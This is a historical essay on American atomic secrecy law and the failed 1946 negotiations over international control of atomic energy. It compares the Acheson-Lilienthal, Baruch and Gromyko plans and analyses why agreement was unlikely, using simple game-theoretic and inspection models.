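The best case for atomic secrecy comes from 1940, before the law required it. Scientists in the United States discovered that pure graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor, and they agreed not to publish the result. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Quist suggests that publishing the American result might have changed the German programme considerably. But secrecy also drew attention to the work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that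 the leading fission scientists had stopped publishing in American journals, concluded that their work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

After the war, secrecy could delay rivals by less time. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so perfect secrecy about the first bomb might have delayed the Soviet programme by roughly that long. The 1946 Act could not have achieved this, because Fuchs had already passed on the design, but it could protect later improvements. Bethe thought the idea of the atomic bomb had involved no real secret, but he believed that the hydrogen bomb did. Delaying a rival's programme by even a year could matter a great deal in a crisis.

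Secrecy also hurt people it was supposed to help. Early war planners assumed 196 atomic bombs when the United States had fewer than ten; the official count for 1946 is nine. That error made their plan useless, and they were not cleared to know the real number. This is a strong argument against hiding the size of the stockpile from the people who plan its use, but a weaker one against Restricted Data as such. The number was already a closely held Army secret before the Act, and a narrower law could have protected it just as tightly.

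The breadth of the category caused other problems more directly. Because everything in it was secret by default, someone had to review the hundreds of thousands of wartime documents the AEC inherited before it could release them, and more than a year passed before it had released a substantial number. Even after the AEC relaxed its rules in August 1948, unclassified research on uranium, plutonium and reactors remained practically impossible. Harris describes how officials also secretly stretched the category to cover facts that might damage the AEC's position, including experiments in which doctors injected patients with plutonium without their consent.

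Secrecy therefore seems to have been most useful when it protected a particular fact that a rival would struggle to rediscover. The 1946 definition protected such facts, but it protected routine physics and information that embarrassed the AEC just as strictly.

### Restricted Data in 2026

The 1954 definition is still law. The Secretary of Energy now exercises the AEC's power to release data, and how much is released depends heavily on who holds the office. Hazel O'Leary, Secretary from 1993 to 1997, released a complete list of American nuclear tests and the quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in the government's stocks. The Federation of American Scientists judges this the biggest break with nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report, but concedes that her successors did not continue it.

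McMahon's rule that officials could only shrink the category no longer holds completely. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) reported that the Energy Department wanted to move some weapon design information from Formerly Restricted Data back into Restricted Data, which the Act did not permit. Congress changed the law in January 2013 to allow it.

The government maintains that the law still covers private discoveries. Since 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary has been able to decide that privately generated information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Federation knew of no later one when it reviewed the subject in 2021.

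A president acting alone probably can't release Restricted Data. Congress set the release procedure by statute and lets the president decide only when the Energy and Defense departments disagree about information on military use. The question arose in practice in 2023, when prosecutors charged Donald Trump with illegally keeping documents after he left office, including one marked Formerly Restricted Data. Experts quoted in Inquirer News' *Trump lacked power to declassify secret nuclear arms document, experts say* thought he could not have declassified it by himself. A judge dismissed the case in July 2024 without ruling on that question.

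## International ownership of dangerous atomic activities

Congress could hand the American plants to a civilian commission, but it could not stop other countries from building their own. Supporters of international control hoped a world authority would prevent this. Governments considered three main plans in 1946. A board of American consultants wanted an international body to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose as his delegate to the United Nations talks, revised the board's plan and added punishments for violations. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed banning the bomb first and working out the controls later.

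### How the talks got a forum

On 15 November 1945, 101 days after Hiroshima, Truman issued the Agreed Declaration with Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, the British and Canadian prime ministers. They gave three reasons for seeking international control: the bomb was destructive on a new scale, no adequate military defence against it existed, and no country could keep a monopoly on it. They proposed a United Nations commission to work out the details. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), the speech that opened the talks, quoted their warning that no safeguards could by themselves guarantee against "a nation bent on aggression".

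The Soviet Union joined the effort at a conference in Moscow, where the Soviet, British and American foreign ministers proposed the same commission on 27 December. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946, in its first resolution. The Assembly asked the new commission, the UNAEC, for proposals on four subjects: exchanging basic scientific information, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from national arsenals, and protecting states that kept the rules "by way of inspection and other means". The work was to proceed in stages, with success at each stage building confidence for the next. The Assembly did not specify whether removing the weapons or starting inspections should come first, and the United States and the Soviet Union soon disagreed about the order.

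The UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) had twelve members, the eleven countries then on the Security Council plus Canada. It took decisions by majority, according to its *Report to the Security Council* (1946), and its chairmanship rotated monthly among the members in alphabetical order. But it could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. The Soviet Union could therefore block a proposal there even after being outvoted in the UNAEC.

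### Seven weeks of study

The United States had promised to negotiate before it had a plan. On 7 January 1946 James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the controls needed to protect the American government. Its members included Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former senior official in the War Department. They soon decided they needed full-time help, and on 23 January appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal was its chairman, Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist, and the other three were executives from New Jersey Bell Telephone, Monsanto and General Electric.

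The five visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and worked on little else for more than seven weeks. At first they expected only to list the options and their drawbacks, but within a month they had agreed on the essentials of a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out the plan and soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The State Department published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as official policy.

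### Why the board rejected inspection alone

After Hiroshima, many people's first idea was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to make sure nobody built one. The board began with this idea and unanimously rejected it.

Atomic power and bombs require much of the same work, so a treaty that allowed reactors but forbade plutonium weapons would ban only one purpose of that work. Inspectors would have to determine what a government intended, or track the material so closely that the government's intentions did not matter.

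Barnard and colleagues thought close tracking was hopeless as the only safeguard. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as instruments, and follow the movements of scientists and probably even students. The board expected Americans to dislike this as much as anyone, and doubted that able scientists would take on what it called an "immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research themselves would fall behind the people they were inspecting, and could hardly search for a factory that used a principle they didn't know about.

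Finally, a ban enforced only by inspection would leave countries competing for uranium and plants. Each would suspect the others of cheating and so have a reason to cheat too.

The point about expertise was strong in 1946, when most of the people who understood enrichment on an industrial scale had worked for the Manhattan Project. It is weaker as a permanent rule, since inspectors can be trained and the IAEA has inspected nationally owned plants for decades. The board also didn't show how it calculated the figure of 300 inspectors, or compare it with the thousands of people an international body would need to run the same plant. The argument about rivalry has held up better, because a country with its own enrichment plant can expel even the best inspectors and keep the plant.

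### Dangerous and safe activities

The board instead proposed to take dangerous work away from countries altogether. It considered an activity dangerous if the activity solved, or could with subtle changes solve, one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, or turning the plutonium or uranium-235 into a weapon.

| Activity | Class | The board's reason |
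|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and research | Safe | They cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | They hold little material and make very little more |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel, without extra uranium or thorium | Safe with some supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
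| Finding, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | It supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | It can produce bomb material |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | It can produce bomb material |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | It helps turn material into weapons |

This division depended on uranium being indispensable to atomic energy. If someone could get atomic energy from clay or iron, as one high official had reportedly predicted, nobody could control the raw material. The board was confident this would not happen. Thorium could also be turned into an explosive, but only with a substantial amount of uranium to start the process. In September 1946 the UNAEC's scientific committee, which had a Soviet member, agreed that uranium and thorium were the only known raw materials for atomic energy.

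The board was less far-sighted about fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. It wrote that keeping such reactions going on earth would be impossible for the foreseeable future, and it did not mention a fusion bomb, which the United States tested six and a half years later. Physicists at Los Alamos had studied the idea during the war, so secrecy may explain the omission. The error did little damage to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb contains a fission bomb, which needs uranium or plutonium.

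A more serious problem was that a country could cheat with very little uranium. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, so a country that recovered half the uranium-235 in its natural uranium would need roughly 14 tonnes of natural uranium for a similar bomb. Even if the ore contained only 0.1 per cent uranium, this would require 14,000 tonnes of rock, which a modest mine could dig up in a few months. The board expected rich deposits to be limited to a few areas with unusual geology, but a government that wants bombs can afford to mine poor ones. The Soviet Union was soon doing so in Central Asia and East Germany.

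The board answered that a secret programme would also need refineries, reactors or enrichment plants, and a weapons laboratory, and nobody could hide all of these. That was probably too optimistic. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence analysts still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which took place in August 1949. But the analysts had no right to enter the Soviet Union, where the board's plan would have put geologists and engineers.

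### Denaturing

The activities listed as safe depended heavily on denatured fuel, which was supposed to work in a reactor but not be readily usable in a bomb. The Authority would denature fissile material by mixing in another isotope of the same element. Chemical processing could not remove the added isotope, so a country that wanted a bomb would have to build an isotope separation plant.

If this worked, governments and companies could own power stations without much supervision. The board calculated that for every kilowatt from these safe reactors, the dangerous ones that made their fuel would produce about another kilowatt. About half the world's atomic power would therefore come from an international monopoly, and the rest would be open to competition.

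The public took denaturing to be more reliable than the board had claimed, partly because the technical details were secret. Groves called together twelve scientists, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, who had both been on the board. They issued a clarification on 9 April, twelve days after the Department of State released *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or only some months if the plant already existed. Unless there was good reason to think that no such plant existed, they wrote, it would be unwise to count on a delay of even a year. They still expected denaturing to help somewhat.

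How much denaturing helps depends on the element. Uranium-235 can be diluted with uranium-238, and at 20 per cent uranium-235 or less, a bomb would need hundreds of kilograms of material and be too unwieldy to be practical. But at 20 per cent, most of the enrichment needed for a bomb would already be done. For every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 965 to reach 20 per cent and only another 27 to reach 90 per cent. The board's plan would also have placed enrichment plants in several countries, so a government that seized one would have had the equipment to undo the denaturing.

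Denaturing uranium posed a second difficulty. The board called a power reactor safe only if nobody added uranium or thorium to it, since these would turn into new explosive material. But the obvious way to denature uranium-235 is to dilute it with uranium-238, so the denatured fuel itself would slowly make plutonium.

Plutonium is harder to denature. The proposed denaturant was plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. These neutrons can start the chain reaction before the core is fully compressed, which weakens the explosion. The twelve scientists admitted that in some cases denaturing would only reduce a weapon's effectiveness "by a large factor". A bomb with a tenth of the power of the Nagasaki bomb would still destroy much of a city centre, and better designs can avoid most of the loss of power. In 1962 the United States successfully exploded a device made with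 what its government described as reactor-grade plutonium.

Diluting uranium is still a useful precaution, but denaturing failed to make reactors safe under any owner, because it still required inspectors and did not work well for plutonium. Without denaturing, the world authority would have had to run nearly all atomic power stations itself or inspect them closely, and the board had hoped to avoid both.

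### What the Authority would do

The board proposed an international body called the Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's useful uranium and thorium, or control them through leases, and would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. It would lease denatured fuel to countries for research and power. It would also have its own laboratories, and only they could legally do research on atomic explosives, so that the Authority would be the first to learn of a new way to make a bomb.

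Under this arrangement, a government that opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law whatever it said the mine was for, so inspectors would no longer need to prove its intention. The board compared such a violation to a "red light". Much of the checking would happen during ordinary work. Geologists looking for new deposits would notice illegal mines, and engineers advising on a licensed reactor would see how its owners were using it. The board expected such work to attract better people than policing would.

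International ownership was the strongest part of the plan, but the Authority would still have to find sites that nobody had declared. Its staff would have access to mines, licensed reactors and areas they were surveying. The board suggested that if they suspected there was a factory elsewhere, they take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the country's government to let them in. A refusal would be suspicious, but it could give the government time to move the equipment.

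The Authority's monopoly on explosives research carried a risk. The Authority would recruit people from many countries and teach some of them more about bombs than anyone else knew, and they could take that knowledge home. The board judged that stopping the research would be more dangerous, because nobody would then know what a violator might discover.

The plan left many questions open, including how to pay countries for their uranium, which mines to work first and who would get the electricity. Some part of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council, would supervise the Authority much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies.

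### Plants in many countries

The Authority would have no army capable of defending its plants, and the board thought United Nations guards could be little more than a token. The board therefore proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs. The seizure would be obvious, and no country would get far ahead of the others.

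Suppose the Authority had plants in four countries. If one country seized its plant, the other three could seize theirs, and that prospect might well deter the first. If deterrence failed, however, all four would be racing to build bombs with plants the Authority had built for them, and countries without a plant would have to rely on the others for protection. Baruch estimated that a country could make a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The plan would have given about a year's warning, which is valuable, but it would also have spread the equipment to places that had never had it.

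The board wanted the United States to remain "relatively secure" if the plan collapsed. This would be easy during the transition because the plants were already in the United States. Once the plan was in full operation, the country's only special advantage would be the experience of its engineers.

### Who would give up what, and when

The Authority would first survey and control uranium and thorium, then take control of the production plants. Weapons research could come last. The United States would share its secrets along the way, starting with enough theory for other delegates to understand the proposals. Acheson's committee estimated that this first disclosure might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build bombs within five years. It seriously doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could build them that quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three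 and a half years later, with help from its spies.

Neither the committee nor the board set a date for the United States to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues argued that, beyond a few necessary first steps, the timetable might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. This separated engineering from diplomacy too neatly. In the plan's early years, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs and the factories to make more. A Soviet official could have accepted every technical argument in the report and still objected to this sequence.

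### What Baruch changed

Truman appointed Baruch in March 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a congressional committee, describes the proposal Baruch presented on 14 June as a combination of the board's ideas and his own. Baruch kept the Authority, its monopoly on explosives research, the scattering of plants and the licensing of safer work. His main changes concerned punishment and ownership.

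The board had expected other countries to respond to a violation, "either alone or in concert", but had not designed a procedure. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb without permission;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
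- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

He asked that the penalties be as immediate and certain as possible, but left the negotiators to decide what they would be. He also suggested punishing individuals, as the Allies were then trying to do at Nuremberg.

Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could impose penalties only if none of its five permanent members objected. Baruch asked them to give up this right in atomic cases, so that there would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The better argument for this was that a permanent member could use the veto to block any decision, however long the debate lasted. Baruch argued that a violation would leave too little time for debate, but he also estimated that a country that seized a plant might need a year to make a bomb.

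Removing the veto could have mattered if the offender was a smaller country with a powerful ally on the Security Council, but much less if it was the United States or the Soviet Union. Baruch's clause would have given governments legal permission to punish either country. But doing so might have meant a world war, and they would have decided whether to fight one by comparing the armies and bombs on each side.

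Bernard Baruch was more cautious about ownership than the Acheson-Lilienthal board. He proposed "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, so a country or company could remain the legal owner of a plant while the international Authority ran it. The Authority would still own the fissile material the plant produced. It would also bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", but the arrangements would vary with the geology and economics of each deposit. This could have made the plan easier for mining companies and governments to accept, but it blurred the board's simplest rule, that only the Authority could legally run a mine.

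Baruch also wanted an early and complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, and he said that nobody could plan mining and distribution fairly without the results. The board had also put raw materials first, so this was more a change of emphasis than a new idea. One of the first demands on a closed country such as the Soviet Union would therefore be for a map of its strategic minerals.

Baruch was more definite than the board about what would happen to American bombs. The United States would stop making them and dispose of those it had, but only after countries had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. He also told delegates that the public had overestimated denaturing, and that denatured fuel would need safeguards of its own.

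### Gromyko's ban

Gromyko presented a much shorter plan on 19 June. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed that countries promise never to use atomic weapons and to stop making and storing them. They would destroy all weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violators. Gromyko repeated these terms two years later, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948).

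He did not reject control entirely. He proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials, and one to draft the ban and consider policing and sanctions. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported home that evening that he had stressed the importance of unanimity without dealing explicitly with the veto. He was clearer later that summer when, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Atomic Energy Control*, he explained that the Security Council would impose any sanctions, which meant keeping the veto, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

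Only the United States had bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme, but nobody would have had the right to check that it had until the second committee's proposals took effect. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) objected that the plan banned weapons without setting up a system of inspection or sanctions at the same time, unless the Security Council approved one, which seemed unlikely.

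Gromyko replied in 1948 that a country could break any international agreement, and that governments still found agreements worth making. This argument is less convincing for atomic weapons, because a few hidden bombs could decide a war. Soviet officials would have faced the same problem. The size of the American stockpile was secret, so without inspectors they could not have known whether the United States had destroyed all its bombs. Gromyko also argued that it made no sense to set up controls before deciding what they were supposed to enforce. That point is reasonable, and a treaty could have included both a ban and a date for inspections to begin.

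| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an international body owns | Uranium and thorium (or leases on them), production plants, fissile material | Fissile material; ownership or managerial control of plants and ores | Nothing |
| What it inspects | Mainly raw materials; also licensed reactors, and suspected sites after a court's request | Raw materials, dangerous plants and licensed activities | Nothing at first; a committee would propose methods |
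| Who gives up what first | All countries give up control of uranium and thorium; the United States shares some theory but sets no date for giving up bombs | Countries accept controls and punishments; the United States then gives up its bombs | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| Who punishes a violation | Other countries, alone or together | Countries under the treaty, without a veto | National courts; the Security Council, with a veto |

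That summer the UNAEC asked its scientific committee whether effective control was possible. In September the members unanimously reported that they had found no scientific reason to think it was impossible, although the Soviet member added that the committee's information was "limited and incomplete". The committee did not recommend a particular system and left it to the diplomats to decide who should take the first risk.

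## Whether agreement was possible in 1946

The UNAEC's scientists found no technical reason to rule out effective control. Three months later, the commission voted on a plan that the Soviet Union would not support. Whether the talks came close to agreement depends on what Truman and Stalin might have accepted, and there is much more evidence about Truman's government than about Stalin's.

### The vote of 30 December

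On 12 July the UNAEC's first chairman, Herbert Evatt of Australia, named three questions that divided its members: whether a ban on atomic weapons should stand alone or form part of a wider plan, what controls the plan needed, and how those controls would relate to the United Nations, which in practice meant the Security Council and its veto. From mid-October, delegates and experts met about twice a week to work out safeguards for mines, refineries, reactors and enrichment plants in turn.

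On 13 November 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission set itself a deadline of 31 December to report, because some member countries would then lose their seats. On 14 December, the General Assembly unanimously passed a disarmament resolution that gave something to both the United States and the Soviet Union. It placed atomic control "within the framework of the Security Council", but let the controlling bodies take their powers from a separate treaty.

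The UNAEC voted on 30 December, after 28 weeks and 82 meetings by *Time*'s count. Ten members approved the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations, sent home at 6.25 that evening confirms the body and the date, although some later accounts place the vote in the Security Council and OSTI dates it to 31 December. The next morning's *New York Herald Tribune*, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, reported the same result. The abstentions did not stop the plan in the UNAEC. According to the US State Department, the Soviet Union cast its formal veto on 22 June 1948, when the Security Council voted 9 to 2 for an American resolution endorsing the UNAEC's work.

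That day, Gromyko objected that the report left the control system outside the Security Council, amounted to revising the Charter's rules on the veto, and failed to put the ban on weapons first. He offered to go through the latest American proposals item by item. The Australians answered that doing so would throw away six months' work, since Evatt had identified the same problems in July.

The Security Council sent the problem back to the UNAEC in March 1947. The UNAEC produced a second report that September and a third in May 1948, in which it admitted deadlock. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, but the vote did not change Soviet policy. According to a United Nations record, a French delegate reminded the Security Council in 1949 that the UNAEC had itself suggested stopping until the great powers found some basis for agreement. The UNAEC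 stopped meeting that July, and the General Assembly dissolved it in January 1952.

### What Stalin might have accepted

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons for calling the failure overdetermined. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. He expected to catch up, and he opposed foreign inspection on Soviet soil. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Red Army while American troops went home, and some hoped it would win diplomatic concessions. Quarrels over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran were eroding what trust remained. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policy-making would have helped. They think only remote possibilities might have made a difference, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945 or the two countries being roughly equal in military strength.

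Their account of Soviet motives draws heavily on Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* and on the work of David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb. They cite Craig and Radchenko for the view that Moscow proposed its own plan as propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme, without expecting anyone to accept it.

Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, examines eleven Soviet documents, most from the last three months of 1946. On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that its "passive defense" made it look opposed to any verification. On 7 November the foreign minister, Molotov (1946), cabled Stalin that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan for its silence on international control, and proposed adding permanent control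 with special inspection bodies. Stalin (1946) agreed on 9 November and told Molotov to stress in speeches that Moscow had never misused the veto. The wording that Molotov sent later that month put the inspectors "in the system of the Security Council", where the Soviet Union had its veto.

In June Gromyko left inspection to a future committee, and by December the Soviet government had endorsed it in principle. But Molotov was responding to bad publicity, and the offer didn't specify where inspectors could go or who could stop them. Holloway reads the cables as evidence that Stalin followed the talks closely, but that doesn't mean Stalin thought agreement was possible or even desirable.

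Forty years later, Gromyko had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a Soviet bomb. His account is good evidence because he was there, but Stalin gave his diplomats little freedom and may not have told them what terms he would accept. Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that belief was part of Stalin's reason for wanting a bomb, American policy was part of the cause, and both sides of the argument over whether agreement was possible can cite the remark.

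The Soviet record is very thin. In an interview for the Nuclear Museum, Holloway recalled that until the late 1980s he had little to work from except official statements, opaque military writing and information from the American government. By contrast, the index to the US State Department's *United States policy at the United Nations* lists 30 American documents for roughly July to September 1946 alone, including notes of the delegation's staff meetings. Holloway's eleven documents include no discussion of whether to accept the Baruch Plan. The claim that Stalin would have refused any deal is an inference from his actions. The inference is strong because he was spending enormous sums on a bomb, but he never had to respond to a much better offer.

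### What Washington might have done

Barton Bernstein's *The Quest for Security* (1974) and Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) give more weight to American decisions. Both historians worked mainly from American records, before the Soviet archives opened. Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless call Herken's book the most detailed and reliable source on the subject. The disagreement is therefore more about how much a different American policy would have changed than about what happened. Bernstein himself concluded that neither government would take the risks the other required.

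Washington had real alternatives. In December 1945 the State Department had a plan under which a new stage of control could begin before the previous one was complete. Baruch's plan of June 1946 was stricter. It put the survey of Soviet ores near the start and had the United States give up its bombs at the end. The United States also kept making bombs, and in July it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific while the UNAEC was in session.

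Baruch also chose to campaign against the veto. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, since a serious violation would wreck cooperation at the United Nations anyway. Baruch had told the public that removing it was essential, which made it hard for him to give way.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, was the sharpest critic inside the government. He complained to Truman in July, and his criticism became public in September. Wallace thought the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play: the Americans didn't know how far its research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards first, after which Washington would decide "whether we want to continue to play the game".

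Wallace had no inside knowledge of Soviet thinking, but he guessed well from the American proposals how they would look from Moscow. In its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, *Pravda* asked why the United States would be free to make bombs during most of the transition. Truman dismissed Wallace on 20 September, after Wallace criticised American policy towards the Soviet Union in a speech.

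### The problem of who goes first

Wallace was right about the order of concessions, but a better one was hard to find. Suppose one country has bombs and another has none. In stage 1, the country without bombs opens its mines to a survey, and in stage 2 it hands its plants to international managers. In stage 3, the country with bombs gives them up. The table gives invented payoffs for stopping at each point.

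| Where the process stops | Country with bombs | Country without bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 0 | 0 |
| After stage 1 (mines) | 2 | −2 |
| After stage 2 (plants) | 5 | −4 |
| After stage 3 (bombs) | 3 | 3 |

Both countries prefer the finished treaty to no treaty. But after stage 2, the country with bombs would get 5 by stopping and only 3 by continuing, so it would stop. Because the other country expects this, it won't go through stage 2, which would lower its payoff from −2 to −4. It also has no reason to begin stage 1 if the process will end there, so both countries get 0.

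Reversing the order creates the same problem with the other country. Suppose the country with bombs gives them up first and falls to −5, while the other rises to 5 by keeping its plants secret. The second country prefers 5 to the 3 it would get by completing the process, so it abandons the process. Foreseeing this, the first refuses to start. This was more or less the American objection to Gromyko's plan.

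A penalty of more than 2 for breaking off before stage 3 would solve the original problem, but nobody could reliably impose one on the United States or the Soviet Union. Smaller steps would reduce the penalty needed. If the two countries split their concessions into ten equal rounds, the country with bombs would gain only 0.2 by abandoning the last round, so a penalty slightly above 0.2 would be enough. But bombs and secrets are hard to divide into equal steps. A country that keeps a tenth of its bombs may still be able to destroy a city, and a country can't take back the location of a mine once surveyors know it.

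The result also depends on how much the country with bombs values its position after stage 2. If it expected its rival to build a bomb soon, it might value that position at 2 instead of 5, and would then prefer to finish the treaty. But most American officials in 1946 expected to keep their monopoly for years.

### What inspectors would have seen

Even with a fair timetable, the two governments would have had to agree on inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why countries so seldom limit their weapons. A country that keeps its promises can let inspectors in to check, and with enough inspection neither side needs to trust the other. But inspectors also learn other things, which may help their own country to attack.

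In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country might arm in secret and another watches it. A deal without inspectors can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that spies detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer the country for complying, *G* is what it would gain by becoming newly armed, and *k* is the cost of trying. The factor δ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

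With invented values of 0.95 for δ, 0.1 for λ, 1 for *S*, 6 for *G* and 0.05 for *k*, the deal holds only if τ is about 0.5 or more. If spies would catch a secret programme only one time in ten, the other country has to ask for inspectors. Inspectors raise the chance of detection, but they may also discover where the factories are and how well the air force defends them. In some cases, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one country makes the other too vulnerable.

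A survey of Soviet uranium in 1946 would also have given American bombers a list of targets. Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about this. Zaidi and Dafoe name the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot publicly proposed that the United States threaten to bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. The United States had a secret to protect too, because inspectors with full access might have found out how few bombs it had.

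International ownership would have reduced the need for surprise searches, because the managers would have worked in the plants every day. But it would also have placed foreigners permanently inside Soviet industry.

Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the inspections of Iraq after 1991, in the arms talks between the world wars and throughout the Cold War. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had no weapons left to hide, because it thought the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. These cases make the explanation plausible for 1946, but the model can't show how severe the trade-off was then or whether Stalin would have let inspectors in if he had felt safer.

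### How much the hurry mattered

Congress was still arguing over the domestic bill when Baruch presented his plan in June. The scientists were the plan's most natural critics, but they were busy lobbying in Washington. Bernstein found that they gave far more thought to civilian control in 1946 than to the American proposals for international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think the overlap also deepened the split between the parties, because Republicans who backed the Army on the domestic bill tended to side with it against international control too. They suggest the split might have been milder if Congress had dealt with the domestic law later.

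Truman had chosen Baruch in March largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. He gave Baruch real power over policy. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. Truman soon regretted the appointment, but two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve any treaty, and senators might have rejected one negotiated by a delegate they distrusted.

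The year-end deadline did more direct harm, because when the members voted, they had studied the safeguards for mines and plants in detail but had barely discussed how countries would get from the existing situation to full control. The UN Atomic Energy Commission listed this transition among the questions it still had to study, even though it was what Wallace and *Pravda* had complained about. But lack of time can't have been the main obstacle, because the commission had another two and a half years and its members got no closer to agreement.

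American officials also overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Groves believed that the Soviets lacked good uranium, and that using their poor ore quickly would take a "revolution in extraction techniques". One war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Secrecy and condescension explain these errors better than haste does, since Groves was still writing in 1948 that Soviet industry was too crude to come close to the American achievement.

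The errors made failure to reach agreement seem less harmful than it was. If Truman had expected a Soviet test in 1949, he would have had more reason to offer better terms, but also more reason to consider attacking first. Zaidi and Dafoe think solid intelligence about the Soviet programme might have pushed the United States towards war.

The United States and the Soviet Union probably could not have agreed in 1946 on a treaty modelled on either side's plan. Stalin would have had to stop a programme he had just made a priority, and Truman would have had to give up a weapon his advisers were counting on to defend Europe. A narrower agreement is harder to rule out, because neither government seriously tried to negotiate one.

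### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

A few American advisers proposed a narrower agreement in 1952. That April Acheson, by then Secretary of State, appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bush as a member. The panel suggested that the United States postpone its first hydrogen bomb test, due that autumn, and seek an agreement that no country would test one.

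This proposal avoided much of what had been difficult in 1946. Instruments outside a country's borders could detect an explosion that large, so neither country would have to admit inspectors. Neither would have to give anything up first, since both would refrain from testing. If the Soviet Union broke the agreement, the United States would still have its atomic bombs and its research, and could carry out its own test soon afterwards.

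Senior officials rejected the idea in October. Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, wanted any papers on the subject destroyed. The test went ahead on 1 November, three days before the presidential election.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, argued in 1982 that the government had missed a real chance. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, was much less hopeful. He wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint over the weapon as a trick or a sign of weakness. Nobody asked the Soviet government at the time, so there is no Soviet answer to examine.

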